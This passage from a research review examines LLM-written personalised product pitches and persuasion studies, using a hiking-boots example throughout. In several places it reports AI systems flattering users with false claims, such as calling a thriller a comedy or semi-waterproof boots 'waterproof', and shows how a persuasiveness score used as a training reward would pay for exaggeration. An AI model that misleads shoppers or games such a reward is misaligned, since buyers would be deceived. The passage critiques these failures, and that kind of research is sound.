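PURE does not solve the problem of unfaithful reasons, and could make it harder to notice. It looks for reasons that suit the shopper, whether or not they affected the ranking. If a maker had paid for first place, PURE could still produce an accurate explanation, suited to the shopper, of why the boots belonged there. Wang and Liu describe this kind of fit as a dimension of faithfulness, whereas here the word means that a reason played a real part in the choice.

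### Telling people what they said they wanted

*Beyond Persuasion* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2024) examines why systems that recommend films in conversation make false claims. Most of the systems studied ran on GPT-3.5, so the error rates are out of date, but the proposed explanation is still useful.

One paper compared the less credible explanations from a persuasive but unreliable system with its more credible ones. The less credible explanations had more in common with what the user had said earlier and less in common with the facts about the film. If a user asks for something funny, such a system may play up the humour in a thriller. In the paper's example, an assistant recommends *Mission: Impossible* as a comedy. The word "waterproof" in the boots pitch fits the same pattern.

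This correlation, measured by overlap in words and meaning, does not mean that echoing the user is always bad. Qin and colleagues' system, PC-CRS, echoed users even more than the unreliable system did but stayed closer to the facts. Echoing is dangerous when the pitch repeats a customer's wish that the product does not meet.

PC-CRS first chooses one of six persuasive strategies, such as appealing to logic, citing awards or quoting other viewers' ratings. It then writes a draft using the film's details and the conversation. A critic, which is another call to the language model, lists the draft's claims and compares them with the film's details. The critic is not shown the conversation, which is sensible because seeing what the user wants to hear might make it more likely to approve false claims. If the critic finds a fault, the system rewrites the text, for up to two rounds.

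For the boots, the critic would flag the mismatch between "waterproof" and "water-resistant" for correction, and would probably flag "parents love them" too. But its input contains only product information, so it could not check whether the shopper has a child or detect the maker's payment. The loop can therefore correct product claims, but it leaves claims about the shopper and the reason for the pitch largely unchecked.

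GPT-3.5 also simulated the users, and GPT-4o scored the explanations. On two sets of film conversations, PC-CRS scored 4.15 and 4.20 out of 5 for credibility, compared with 3.87 and 3.85 for the best competing system on each. It also scored highest for persuasiveness. In a check on 50 conversations, GPT-4o's scores agreed moderately with those of three people, with correlations of about 0.6.

More rounds of correction made weaker explanations more credible but less persuasive. The researchers read the results and found that the system often just deleted a false claim, which made the text more accurate but left less content in it. A better rewrite would replace the claim with a true selling point, if the product has one.

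False claims may also affect later recommendations. On one dataset, the first film PC-CRS suggested was right 43% of the time, compared with 36% for the best competing system, though on the other dataset the two scored almost the same. Qin and colleagues suspect that false explanations in the conversation make it harder for the recommender to work out what the user likes. A shopping assistant could have the same problem if it wrote "you hike with your child" in one message and treated that as a fact about the customer in the next.

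### A score that overselling can raise

The persuasiveness score in that study compares three answers to the question of how much a user wants to watch a film, each from 1 to 5. GPT-4o gives the first after seeing only the title, the second after reading the pitch, and the third after seeing the full information about the film. The formula is:

persuasiveness = 1 − (informed − after pitch) / (informed − initial)

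Suppose a user's initial interest is 2 and their informed interest is 3. A pitch that raises interest to 3 leaves the user as interested as someone who knows all the facts, and scores 1 − 0/1 = 1. A pitch that raises it to 5 scores 1 − (3 − 5)/(3 − 2) = 3. By this formula, the pitch that misled the user by two points is three times as persuasive as the accurate one.

That score of 3 could not appear in the published averages. Qin and colleagues explain in an appendix that they calculated the score only when interest after the pitch was no higher than informed interest, to keep it between 0 and 1. Oversold pitches are therefore left out of the average, rather than capped at 1 or counted as failures. If one system writes ten pitches that each score 0.8, and another writes five that score 0.8 and five that oversell, both average 0.8. The separate credibility score may reflect some of the difference.

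A developer who used the formula as a training reward and overlooked the appendix would directly reward exaggeration. Penalising the distance between informed interest and interest after the pitch would avoid this. That distance would be 0 for the accurate pitch and 2 for the exaggerated one, and a pitch that undersold the film would also lose points.

### Starting from the facts of a house

In *AI Realtor*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to ensure accuracy before personalising property listings. Their system starts with facts such as price, floor area and number of bathrooms, and has to turn them into selling points such as "bright room", which databases don't record directly. A language model first labelled the selling points in existing Zillow listings, using both the facts and the estate agents' descriptions. A neural network then learned from these labels to estimate, from 0 to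 1, how strongly a house's facts support each selling point. The system keeps those that score at least 0.5.

The network's output matched the labels about 69% of the time. The labels were uncertain, since the language model's matched those of human annotators in only about 60% of cases, and the annotators agreed with one another about as often. Another risk is that the network learns estate agents' habits. If agents routinely call south-facing flats "bright", it will learn to do the same, even when a tower block blocks the light.

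To personalise the listing, the system asks each buyer to rate how much the selling points matter, and keeps a selling point if

support + c × (buyer's rating − baseline rating) ≥ 0.5

where c sets the strength of personalisation. This lets a buyer's wishes make up for weak evidence. Suppose the facts support "quiet" at only 0.3, which is below the normal cut-off. If c is 0.1, the baseline rating is 3 and the buyer rates quiet at 5, the total is 0.3 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5, and "quiet" goes on the list of points to stress. The writing model still has the facts and decides how to use the list, but the rule builds in a mild form of the catering that Qin and colleagues warn about. A safer rule would require enough support first and use the buyer's ratings only to choose among the selling points that pass.

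The system also looks for selling points that are rare among comparable properties. One participant liked learning that a flat's ample storage was unusual at its price. Another read that a flat was in the top 2% for amenities and called the claim "nonsense". The statistic may have been accurate, but the reader had no way to check or picture it.

About 100 Illinois residents who knew the Chicago housing market each compared ten pairs of property descriptions, without being told who or what wrote them. Wu and colleagues summarise the results as Elo ratings, which are used in chess; the bigger the gap between two ratings, the more often the higher-rated side is expected to win. The full system, which used GPT-4o, scored 1,318, and professional estate agents scored 947. GPT-4o given only the facts and a simple prompt scored 1,052. A version with grounded selling points but no personalisation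 scored 1,151, so the system did not need personal data to beat the agents.

Wu and colleagues also report that participants preferred the full system's descriptions to the agents' 70% of the time. By their own formula, a gap of 371 points would imply about 89%. Both figures clearly favour the system, but the 70% is easier to interpret. The participants chose between descriptions and did not visit or buy the properties, so the result shows only which text they found more attractive.

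GPT-4o checked each description against the property's recorded facts. Some details, such as the number of bathrooms, had to match exactly, while others, such as the address, had some leeway. People repeated the check. In both checks, the system was more accurate than the agents on details that had to match exactly, and about as accurate on the rest. Some of the agents' errors were minor, such as rounding 1,828 square feet up to "nearly 2,000" while also printing the exact number.

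This check covers only recorded facts that the description mentions. If the boots' specifications list their weight and water protection, the boots pitch scores 50%, with one of two facts right, compared with a statement precision of 20%. If the specifications list only the weight, the same pitch scores 100%. The check doesn't cover many of the persuasive phrases in the system's printed examples, including promises of a sound investment. One listing describes a flat as ideal for "a single mother seeking convenience and safety", which is partly a claim about the reader and can't be confirmed from recorded facts such as the number of bathrooms.

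### A repair for each kind of claim

Claims about the product are the easiest to correct because the evidence already exists. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* describes some systems that retrieve linked facts before writing and others that train the model further on recommendation data. A shop can also add a critic like the one in PC-CRS. The extra model call adds delay and expense, but the shop could check each product claim once and reuse the approved wording for many customers.

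A claim like "parents love them" needs evidence the shop can count, such as reviews by parents. If 40 of 50 such reviews are positive, the pitch can give those numbers. If the shop has no reviews by parents, the model should not mention other parents.

The simplest way to avoid false claims about the shopper is to describe the purchase record instead of the person. "You hike with your child" states a guess as fact, but "you bought a child carrier" is true even if the carrier was a gift. The second wording may sound less warm, and some people will dislike being reminded that the shop keeps a record of their purchases.

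The language model writing a pitch often does not receive the information it needs to explain why a product was recommended. The recommender can pass on the factors that raised the product's score, as Sani and colleagues' FIRE does, but these must include any payments that raised it. If the shop cannot or will not supply the reasons, the model can still describe the product's merits, as long as it does not present them as the reasons for the recommendation by writing "so we chose".

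With these repairs, the boots pitch might read:

> Two of your reviews mention leaks. These boots are water-resistant, not fully waterproof. They weigh 1.2 kg a pair. Their maker paid for them to appear first.

All of these statements have support, and none of them mentions a child. Wang and Liu's measure might still penalise the pitch for mentioning the weight, because nothing in the account shows that this shopper cares about it. That seems a little strict for hiking boots, since most people would want to know the weight of boots they will wear all day.

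## Whether personalisation makes a message more persuasive

The corrected boots pitch opens with "Two of your reviews mention leaks." A shop would want to know whether that sentence persuades anyone, or whether a text written for everyone would sell just as many boots with the same facts. To find out, the shop would have to compare the pitch with a second text, and the result can depend on which text it chooses.

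In an invented example, readers rate three pitches from 1 to 7. A pitch written for their own profile scores 5.0, a generic one 4.9, and one written for somebody else's profile 4.4. Personalisation adds 0.1 points compared with the generic pitch, but 0.6 compared with the mismatched one. Of that 0.6, 0.5 is the harm done by the mismatch, which a shop can avoid by sending everyone the generic pitch.

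A shop deciding whether to personalise should therefore compare with generic text. The mismatched score still matters, because some profiles are wrong. If a profile is right with probability p, the average score of the shop's personalised pitches is

5.0 × p + 4.4 × (1 − p)

The average reaches 4.9, the generic text's score, when p is about 0.83, so the profile has to be right about five times in six for the personalised text to do as well. The personality predictions that Gladstone and colleagues made from bank records would put about 55 people in 100 on the correct side of the middle. At that accuracy the average would be 4.73, so the shop would do better to send everyone the generic text.

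Some experiments compare a model's personalised text with a human's unpersonalised text, which changes both the writer and the personalisation. Others compare the personalised text with no text, which measures the effect of the whole text, including its plain description of the product.

### Two early answers

Two much-cited papers from 2024 seemed to disagree. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT match messages to readers' psychological profiles. Across four studies with 1,788 people, the personalised messages had significantly more influence than "non-personalized" ones. According to *Tailored to you* (2026), the topics included consumer marketing, politics and health, and the profiles covered traits such as personality and political ideology.

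The word "non-personalized" could describe a generic message or one aimed at a different personality, and the invented scores above show how much that matters. The outcomes also varied, with some participants rating how persuasive a message was and others saying how much they would pay or donate. A survey of the field, *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), notes that the effects on payments and donations were smaller and less consistent than those on ratings. For a shop, the amount people would pay is more useful than their ratings.

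Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, gave participants' details to GPT-4, which wrote each person a political message in real time. The messages were persuasive, but on average the tailored ones were no more persuasive than untargeted ones. The study makes the comparison with generic text that a shop needs, but politics is a very different subject from shopping.

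The two results are compatible because the studies personalised on different things. Hackenburg and Margetts used demographic attributes. Teeny and Matz reply that tailoring to someone's age or party shouldn't help if the person doesn't care much about it, and that personality or moral values would work better (summarised in *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026). In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agree that their result is not conclusive. They had tested one model with one way of prompting, and expected later experiments to find some advantage from personalisation.

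*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared a generic message on controversial US issues with tailored messages and with interactive ones designed to make people think harder. Neither the tailored nor the interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than the generic one.

### GPT-4 against human debaters

The best-known figures in favour of personalisation come from Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. In the experiment, 900 participants debated with GPT-4 or with another person. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reports that GPT-4 had a 64.4% success rate when it had personal information about its opponent, and that personalisation raised the odds of persuasion by 81.2% compared with a human who had no such information.

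The 64.4% and 81% figures are almost certainly the same result, because a 64.4% success rate means odds of 64.4 to 35.6, or about 1.81 to 1, which is 81% better than even. More importantly, both figures compare GPT-4 with a human debater, so GPT-4 may have won because it had its opponent's details, because it argues better than most people, or both. Isolating the effect of personalisation requires comparing GPT-4 with and without those details. The experiment included both versions, but neither figure compares them.

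Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined seven studies that compared the persuasiveness of language models and people. The studies included 12 effects and 17,422 participants. Models and people were about equally persuasive, with an average difference of 0.02 standard deviations in the models' favour (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09).

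Only one of the meta-analysis's 12 effects involved personalisation. It came from the GPT-4 debates and accounts for 300 participants, less than 2% of the total. The seven studies covered politics, health, propaganda and a quiz, but not shopping. Its search stopped in May 2025 and required a human comparison, which would have excluded an experiment that only compared a model's personalised text with its own generic text. The meta-analysis is therefore useful on whether models can match human writers, but it provides almost no evidence on what personalisation adds.

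### Half a point among 77,000 people

The largest direct test is also political. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and a control group had no persuasive conversation.

The researchers personalised in three ways. In the simplest, the model's prompt included the participant's starting opinion and their written explanation of it. The other two methods added nine facts such as age, gender and party. One used all this material to train the model on past conversations, and the other used it to train a reward model that picked the most promising reply. Without personalisation, a conversation moved people by an average of 8.5 points. Personalisation added 0.43 points, with a 95%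 confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64, and no method in any of the studies added more than one point.

Personalisation appears to work here, and with this many participants the effect is unlikely to be chance, but it increases the persuasive effect by only about 5%. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Using a reward model to choose the best of at least 12 candidate replies added 2.32 points for two open models, but only about 0.6 for the leading commercial ones, which were already more persuasive.

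Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 factual claims and found that the prompts and training methods behind these larger gains in persuasion also made models less accurate. A shop that trained its model to persuade instead of personalising its pitches could well sell more, but it would risk invented claims like those that appeared when other researchers trained a model to convince a simulated juror.

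A product pitch is also a single short text that the reader can't reply to. In the same research, a 200-word message from GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points, while a conversation with the model moved them by about 9. The 0.43 figure comes from conversations, in which a model can learn about people as they talk, even without a profile. Personalisation might add more to a one-off text, where the model has only the profile to use, but these figures don't show whether it does.

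### A phone for open-minded people

In *LLM-Generated Ads*, Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 for two one-line advertisements for an imaginary phone, the Xphone. One was aimed at people high in openness, who enjoy new ideas, and the other at people high in neuroticism, who worry easily. Human experts had also written an advertisement for each group. Each of 400 participants rated one of the four advertisements on a five-point scale and later filled in a personality questionnaire.

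| GPT-3.5 advertisement | Measure | Matched readers | Unmatched readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| For openness | Liking the product | 4.14 | 3.71 |
| For openness | Intention to buy | 4.14 | 3.69 |
| For neuroticism | Liking the product | 3.84 | 4.00 |
| For neuroticism | Intention to buy | 3.77 | 4.15 |

The differences for openness were statistically significant. Those for neuroticism were not, and they ran in the opposite direction to the one expected. Meguellati and colleagues suggest that anxious people become more cautious when an advertisement touches on their anxieties. That is plausible, and if it is right, a shop that infers a customer's worry and writes about it may make its pitch less persuasive.

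The study didn't test a generic text, so it can't show that a personality-matched advertisement beats an ordinary good one. The matched and unmatched columns also describe different people reading the same line. If open-minded people like new phones more than others do, the openness advertisement would appear to work even if its wording had no special appeal to them.

*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024) deals with this second problem. The researchers took ten real political advertisements from Facebook and had a language model score how well each would appeal to openness. They then measured the distance between each reader's openness and each advertisement's score. Matching predicted how persuasive readers found an advertisement after allowing for the reader's own openness and the advertisement's score. Matching therefore seems to have a real effect, at least on ratings.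 But this analysis compares closer matches with poorer ones, so it partly measures how much a bad match lowers ratings.

Meguellati and colleagues found a stronger preference for AI-made advertisements in a second experiment, which used no personalisation. They showed 800 people two Xphone advertisements, one made with AI and one by humans, both using the same general technique, such as expert authority or popularity with other buyers. People preferred the AI version 59.1% of the time. In the first experiment, when participants saw all four lines together, they chose one of the two written by GPT-3.5 only 51.1% of the time. The results show that an advertisement can improve a good deal without any data about the reader. They don't prove that general techniques beat personalisation, because the models were newer in the second experiment, the pictures differed as well as the words, and a researcher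 had picked the best AI result by eye.

### Six charities and ten cents

Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, tested all three kinds of text using real money. They sorted US participants into 24 groups by age, gender, politics and religiosity. Each participant read six short posts asking for donations to cancer charities. GPT-4.5 wrote three of the posts and people wrote the other three, and each set of three contained a personalised, a generic and a mismatched post. Participants could keep a ten-cent bonus or divide some or all of it among the charities.

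In the first study, with 658 participants, personalised posts raised no more money than generic ones, and mismatched posts raised less. In the second, with 642 participants, personalised posts raised more than generic ones. The table shows the second study's averages.

| Second study | Personalised | Generic | Mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the bonus given to each post, all writers | 13.7% | 11.1% | 11.0% |
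| Rated persuasiveness, GPT-4.5's posts (1 to 7) | 4.93 | 4.94 | 4.55 |
| Rated persuasiveness, people's posts (1 to 7) | 4.53 | 4.40 | 4.44 |

The ratings of GPT-4.5's posts are close to the invented scores for the boots. The personalised post was rated 0.38 points higher than the mismatched post but no higher than the generic one, so a researcher who compared it only with the mismatched post would have reported that personalisation worked.

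Donations in the second study followed a different pattern. Personalised posts earned 2.6 percentage points more than generic ones, or about a quarter of a cent per post, while mismatched posts earned almost exactly the same as generic ones. Caffier and colleagues write that mismatched posts consistently underperformed, but compared with generic posts, this is true only of their ratings and of donations in the first study.

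The second study also doesn't show how much of its gain came from the language model, because its donation averages combine posts by GPT-4.5 and by people. The researchers reused GPT-4.5's posts from the first study but recruited new human writers, who now wrote for their own demographic group and could win $10 for a successful post. Caffier and colleagues think this closer match between writer and reader explains why personalisation worked better the second time. If so, the improvement came from the human writers. However, the statistical test showed no clear difference between GPT-4.5 and the human writers in how much personalisation helped.

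How often a profile must be right for personalising to help depends heavily on the measure. For donations, the break-even point is only about 4% of the time, because a wrong guess barely reduces them. For ratings, averaged over both kinds of writer, it is about 74%. For GPT-4.5's posts alone, even a perfect profile would not have raised the ratings. All these figures are based on small differences, so a shop shouldn't use any of them as its own threshold.

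The mismatches were also extreme. An older, religious, right-leaning man would see a post written for a young, non-religious, left-leaning woman. A shop's mistakes are usually narrower, such as assuming that a customer who bought a gift for a child is a parent. They may also be easier to notice, because a line like "you hike with your child" makes the error explicit, while a post can appeal to young women without mentioning them.

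### Explaining floods through hobbies

A model can also personalise a message by keeping the same arguments but explaining them through the reader's interests. Yazan and colleagues asked 407 people in the UK for their job or field of study and their hobbies, then described a fictional city that needed flood barriers, where experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks. An assistant running on GPT-5.4 argued that the experts had exaggerated those risks, using the same counterarguments for everyone. For some participants, it said it would explain things through their background and used analogies based on it. Some versions were also warm, with greetings, praise and emojis.

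The plain, neutral assistant was the most persuasive, as measured by the drop in people's confidence in the experts on a scale from 0 to 100. Adding personal analogies made that drop about 7 points smaller, and adding warmth alone had a similar effect. An assistant that was both warm and personal did about as well as the neutral one. With each assistant, between 54% and 60% of the people who had first approved the budget changed their minds, with no detectable difference between the versions.

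The personal references made answers about 21 words longer without adding anything about floods or budgets. Yazan and colleagues suggest that this padding may have weakened the arguments. When they allowed for length and readability, the separate losses from analogies and warmth were no longer statistically significant. A sudden mention of the reader's hobbies may also seem odd in a neutral answer, but less so in a friendly one. A sales pitch that begins "As a keen hiker" carries the same risk, though sales pitches are usually friendly.

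Yazan and colleagues also describe earlier political experiments by Lin and colleagues. In three of these, every participant talked to a personalised chatbot, and personalisation appeared to be the chatbot's most effective strategy in a later analysis. A fourth experiment added a group without personalisation and found no significant difference in persuasion. The chatbots may have personalised more in conversations that were already going well, which could explain the earlier result.

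In a very small study from November 2026, *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) used bodily readings instead of profiles. They gave a chatbot hidden readings of people's heart rate and pupil size from a virtual-reality headset while it argued against their opinions. The 24 participants rated it 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale than the same chatbot without the readings. But the version with readings also had extra instructions to infer the person's state and choose a suitable tone, and it asked fewer questions. The gain may come from that more assertive style. A fair control would have given the chatbot the same instructions with another person's readings.

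### Films people had already watched

No published controlled experiment seems to have measured how much more a pitch persuades shoppers when it is written from their own real purchase histories or reviews. The closest study uses films.

Feng, Feuerriegel and Shrestha (2025), in *Contextualizing Recommendation Explanations with LLMs*, asked 759 people in the US which popular films they had seen. GPT-4 Turbo then recommended films they hadn't seen. One group got an explanation linking the new film to those they had watched, another got a generic explanation of similar length, and a third got none. Participants rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how willing they were to watch each film.

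The averages were 4.85 with personalised text, 4.36 with generic text and 4.61 with no explanation. Personalised text therefore scored 0.49 points higher than generic text, but only 0.24 higher than no explanation. About half of its apparent advantage over generic text came from the generic text putting people off. Once the researchers allowed for age, viewing habits and other differences, the drop from no explanation to generic text was no longer clearly distinguishable from zero, but the gain from personalised text over no explanation remained, at 0.28 points.

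A generic explanation might lower interest by giving people enough detail to rule a film out. One interviewee said the descriptions had made it clear that the films weren't for him. Such a text would be effective at helping people choose well, even though it would sell fewer tickets.

Among the experiments here, this is the best evidence that a record of past behaviour can make a model's text more persuasive, but part of the gain may come from a more direct sales style. For the personalised text, the researchers told the model to highlight how the film "directly appeals" to the viewing history, while for the other text they only asked for an explanation. They also didn't test mismatched text, which would have shown whether any mention of familiar films has the same effect. Finally, they kept only 759 of the 1,401 people who finished the survey, removing those who failed attention checks,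 answered too fast or admitted answering at random, although real shoppers would include plenty of such people.

The system's data showed which films people had watched, but not whether they had enjoyed them. Feng and colleagues warn that the model tended to treat watching as liking, which is the same mistake as assuming that buyers wanted every purchase for themselves.

In an earlier and smaller study, *Leveraging ChatGPT for Automated Human-centered Explanations in Recommender Systems* (Silva, Marinho and colleagues, 2023), 94 people named three films they loved and three they hated. ChatGPT explained some recommendations by referring to those films and explained others in general terms. When ChatGPT had also chosen the film to suit the person, participants did not find the personalised explanations more personalised, helpful or persuasive than the generic ones. The personalised explanations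 had an advantage only when the film was a random popular title.

Personalised wording may add little when a film is well chosen, since even a generic description of it mentions things the viewer likes. If the same holds for shopping, personalised wording would add most when the product is a poor fit, as can happen when a maker pays for its place in the ranking. A study of 94 people judging films can't establish this, but it is a good reason to test pitches for badly matched products separately.

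### From politics to boots

The political experiments cover only part of what a shop would want to know. People often already have firm opinions on politics, and a message tailored to their age or party gives them no new reason to change sides. Someone looking at boots may have no opinion of them yet. If that person has complained about leaks, the model can use the complaint to choose which fact about the boots to mention first.

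This kind of tailoring changes the content of the pitch, whereas the flood analogies changed only a message's framing. Yazan and colleagues cite earlier work in which matching an explanation to people's criteria for a decision raised their agreement with an AI's advice in two of three tasks. Hackenburg and colleagues found that facts persuade better than other strategies, which also suggests that tailoring content could help, since a purchase history could help a model pick the facts a shopper needs. In a consumer setting, Wu and colleagues found that such tailoring made property listings more attractive, although the buyers had stated their wishes directly.

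The personality studies do concern a product, an imaginary phone, but their researchers measured personality with questionnaires. A shop has to guess it from purchases, which is far less accurate. The effect found using questionnaires is therefore roughly the most a shop could gain from personalising to the same trait. A shop could gain more if it knows something more useful than personality, such as a complaint in the shopper's own words.

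Laboratory studies could also underestimate personalisation. Participants are paid to read every text, so these studies can't fully measure any advantage a personal opening has in getting a busy shopper to read at all. Participants can also rate their willingness to watch a film half a point higher without watching it or paying for it. Live advertising and retail trials can record what people click and buy. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) recorded people's choices between books, but it did so to test the promotion of sponsored products.

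A proper test with the boots would need three pitches of the same length and tone, each with the same number of true product facts. One would draw on the shopper's own account, one on another shopper's account, and one would use no account data. The shop would need to assign the pitches at random and count returns as well as sales.

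## What personalised text does to clicks and purchases in real markets

The text people say they prefer can be a poor guide to what they engage with. In *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues (2026) showed about 200 British women four advertisements for the same travel article and asked which they would be most likely to engage with online. About 37% picked a generic text, and 14% picked one that addressed women directly. When the same texts ran as live advertisements on Meta's platforms, 27% of the women who saw the text addressing women liked, shared, saved or commented on it, compared with 21% for the generic text.

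The survey participants compared four texts side by side, which may make a line addressed to "women" look clumsy. Someone scrolling through Instagram sees one advertisement and decides in a second or two. To find out how personalised text affects sales, a shop therefore needs to test it on real customers.

Live trials can mislead too, because companies rarely change only the wording. Suppose the shop replaces one standard email about boots with thousands of AI-written ones, each about a product a new recommender picked for the recipient. Sales might rise because the model writes better than the old copywriter, people stop seeing the same message every week, the products suit them better, or the wording suits them better. *LLM-Based Intelligent Notification Composition* (Agrawal, 2026) argues that companies often credit the text with gains that came partly from better targeting or timing.

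### A hard walk in Corsica

El Fraihi and colleagues' advertisements all promoted one Guardian article about the GR20, a tough trek across Corsica. Language models wrote the texts and tailored each one to an audience in one of three ways. Some texts changed the tone or form of address, so the one for older people opened with "Fellow adventurers (55+)". Others added themes that were not in the article, such as building resilience. The rest stressed details from the article that might suit the group. Two further versions were not tailored, one with a generic text and one with no text. Every version used the same picture.

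The researchers ran a separate test for each of four audiences. Each version reached 482 to 816 people per audience, and the table shows the percentage who engaged with it.

| Audience | Picture only | Generic text | Fitted tone | Added themes | Selected details |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 26 | 21 | 27 | 26 | 25 |
| Men | 21 | 22 | 20 | 24 | 21 |
| Aged 18 to 24 | 24 | 20 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
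| Aged 55 and over | 13 | 19 | 14 | 20 | 19 |

El Fraihi and colleagues conclude that personalisation did not significantly improve engagement, and that some strategies reduced it for some groups. The only statistically clear reduction was for the fitted tone among older people, who may have been put off by the wording "(55+)".

The statistical model behind these conclusions uses the picture-only advertisement as its baseline, so it doesn't directly compare personalised with generic text. In the table, the texts with added themes beat the generic ones in all four audiences, by one to five percentage points. Across all audiences combined, the figures are about 23% for the themed texts and 21% for the generic ones, a gap slightly larger than chance would usually produce in a single comparison. But with three strategies to compare, at least one such gap is more likely to appear by chance. A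 small gain is therefore possible, but the trial doesn't establish one.

Meta's delivery system makes the figures harder to interpret. Its testing tool gives each version a separate audience, but the system then picks the people in that audience who seem most likely to engage. The wording influences that choice, so two versions can reach different kinds of people. In a further test, El Fraihi and colleagues set no target audience and let Meta decide who saw each advertisement. Men made up 63% of the people who saw the picture alone, but 54% when the text addressed women. Two of the three texts written for people over 55 reduced that group's share from 14% to 8%.

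*LLMs for Customized Marketing Content Generation and Evaluation at Scale* (2025) compares search advertisements that use AI text fitted to search keywords with ones that use text from templates. The AI versions got 8% more clicks on phones and 9% more on computers, but they also appeared 8% and 12% more often. The click-through rate did not change significantly, so most of the extra clicks probably came from the advertisements being shown more often.

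The Corsica trial covers only one article, and it personalised the texts only by age or gender, not by what people had bought. It also measured "likes" rather than purchases, and people can "like" something without spending any money.

### A message for every phone

The largest retail trial of AI-written messages comes from an international online shopping platform. Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, analysed seven experiments the company ran between September 2023 and June 2024. In one, 13.7 million people received marketing messages on their phones. Staff wrote the control group's messages, about 2,000 in all. In the treatment group, about 40% of people saw AI-written messages, in nearly 2.7 million variants, and the rest saw human-written ones. The analysis covers only the first day.

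Average sales in the treatment group were 1.6% higher, or $0.0004 per person. The standard error is about twice the size of this difference, which gives a 95% confidence interval from −4.8% to +8.0%. Fang and colleagues therefore report no detectable effect on sales in their advertising experiments, but the interval is wide enough to include a gain that any shop would want, or a loss.

A group's average sales understate the effect of AI messages when only some of the group see them. If the messages raise sales by 4% among the people who see them, and only 40% of the group do, the group's average rises by 0.4 × 4% = 1.6%. Dividing the measured 1.6% by 0.4 recovers the 4%, provided that the people who saw the messages were chosen at random from the group. The division also widens the interval, to between −12% and +20%, so the larger estimate is no more certain.

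Sales are a noisy measure here because only about 16 people in 10,000 bought anything that day, and they spent between one cent and $501, so a few big orders can shift the average. Order size doesn't affect the share of people who bought, which rose by 3.0%, or about 48 extra buyers per million people. Clicks rose by 3.1%. Both increases were statistically significant, so the messages probably led to some extra purchases, even though the sales figure alone can't show this.

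It is less clear that personalised wording was responsible. About 2.7 million people saw AI messages, with roughly one variant per person, while the average human-written message went to more than 3,000 people. The AI messages therefore differed from the human-written ones in author and variety, as well as in any fit to the reader. The company could have separated the effect of variety from that of fit by shuffling the AI messages among people due to hear about the same product. If the shuffled messages had led to just as many purchases, the fit would have added nothing.

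Fang and colleagues also found that, across the experiments, AI tended to raise sales more among people who had spent less in the previous month. This counts slightly against the idea that knowing people's purchases drove the gains, because a model writing from purchase histories should have more information about frequent buyers. However, frequent buyers may have had less room to buy more.

### An answer where there used to be none

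The same company's other experiments help show what AI can add without a personalised pitch. The table gives the change in sales, with a 95% interval calculated from the published standard errors, and the changes in the share of orders returned and the share of ratings with four or five stars.

| Use of AI | Control group | Sales | Returns | Good ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot for questions before buying | Notice that no service was available | +16.3% (5% to 28%) | +2.1% | +4.5% |
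| Interpreting and translating searches | Basic translation | +2.9% (0.1% to 5.7%) | −1.4% | +0.3% |
| Product descriptions | Human-written text, often little or none | +2.1% (0.4% to 3.7%) | −3.9% | −0.4% |
| Phone messages | Human-written messages | +1.6% (−4.8% to 8.0%) | −11.4% | −1.7% |
| Titles for Google advertisements | Sellers' own titles | −4.5% (−13% to 3%) | no data | no data |

The chatbot's 16.3% sales increase mainly shows the value of answering customers at all. In a further comparison, the chatbot's sales were 3.7% higher than those of human agents, but the difference was not statistically significant. Adding human help for the questions the chatbot couldn't resolve raised sales by 11.5% over human agents alone, though this result was only borderline significant.

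Every shopper who used a given language saw the same product descriptions, so the gain from them required no personal data. On the English-language pages, sales rose by 6.5% for products that previously had under 50 words of description and hardly changed for the rest. The text seems to have worked by giving shoppers information they wanted. A shop with bare product pages would do well to improve them before writing personalised pitches.

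Better searches raised sales by changing which products people saw, without any sales copy. AI writing can also do harm. Advertisements with the AI-written Google titles got 10% fewer clicks. Fang and colleagues suggest this happened because the model, which had no special training in advertising, removed popular phrases such as "New Arrival".

### What returns and ratings can miss

Fang and colleagues tracked returns for a year and found no significant rise in any of the four experiments with returns data. Ratings did not significantly worsen either. This suggests that the AI text did not sell more by misleading people, since some misled customers would probably have returned the products or left poor ratings. It is better evidence than the simulated markets can offer, because these customers received the goods.

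But the figures don't rule out harm. For the chatbot, the interval for returns runs from about −9% to +13%, so a noticeable increase remains possible. In the message experiment, only about one in eight buyers left a rating. A typical order was worth less than $8, and many people would throw away a disappointing item at that price rather than post it back across a border.

The 11.4% drop in returns after the phone messages is also surprisingly large. If only 40% of the buyers saw AI messages and the others behaved as usual, returns among those who saw them must have fallen by about 28%. A short message could help people choose better, but an effect that large seems unlikely. The interval for the whole group runs from about −4% to −19%, and the true effect may well be near −4%.

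Returns and ratings can only record problems that buyers notice. Someone who buys "waterproof" boots in June may not find out that they leak until November, after the shop's deadline for returns. Even then, the buyer might blame the weather rather than the boots. A shopper who likes the boots will keep them and give them five stars without learning that the maker paid for their place in the ranking. A shop that wanted to know whether its pitches misled people would also have to check the claims in them directly.

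### More taps, but no more buyers

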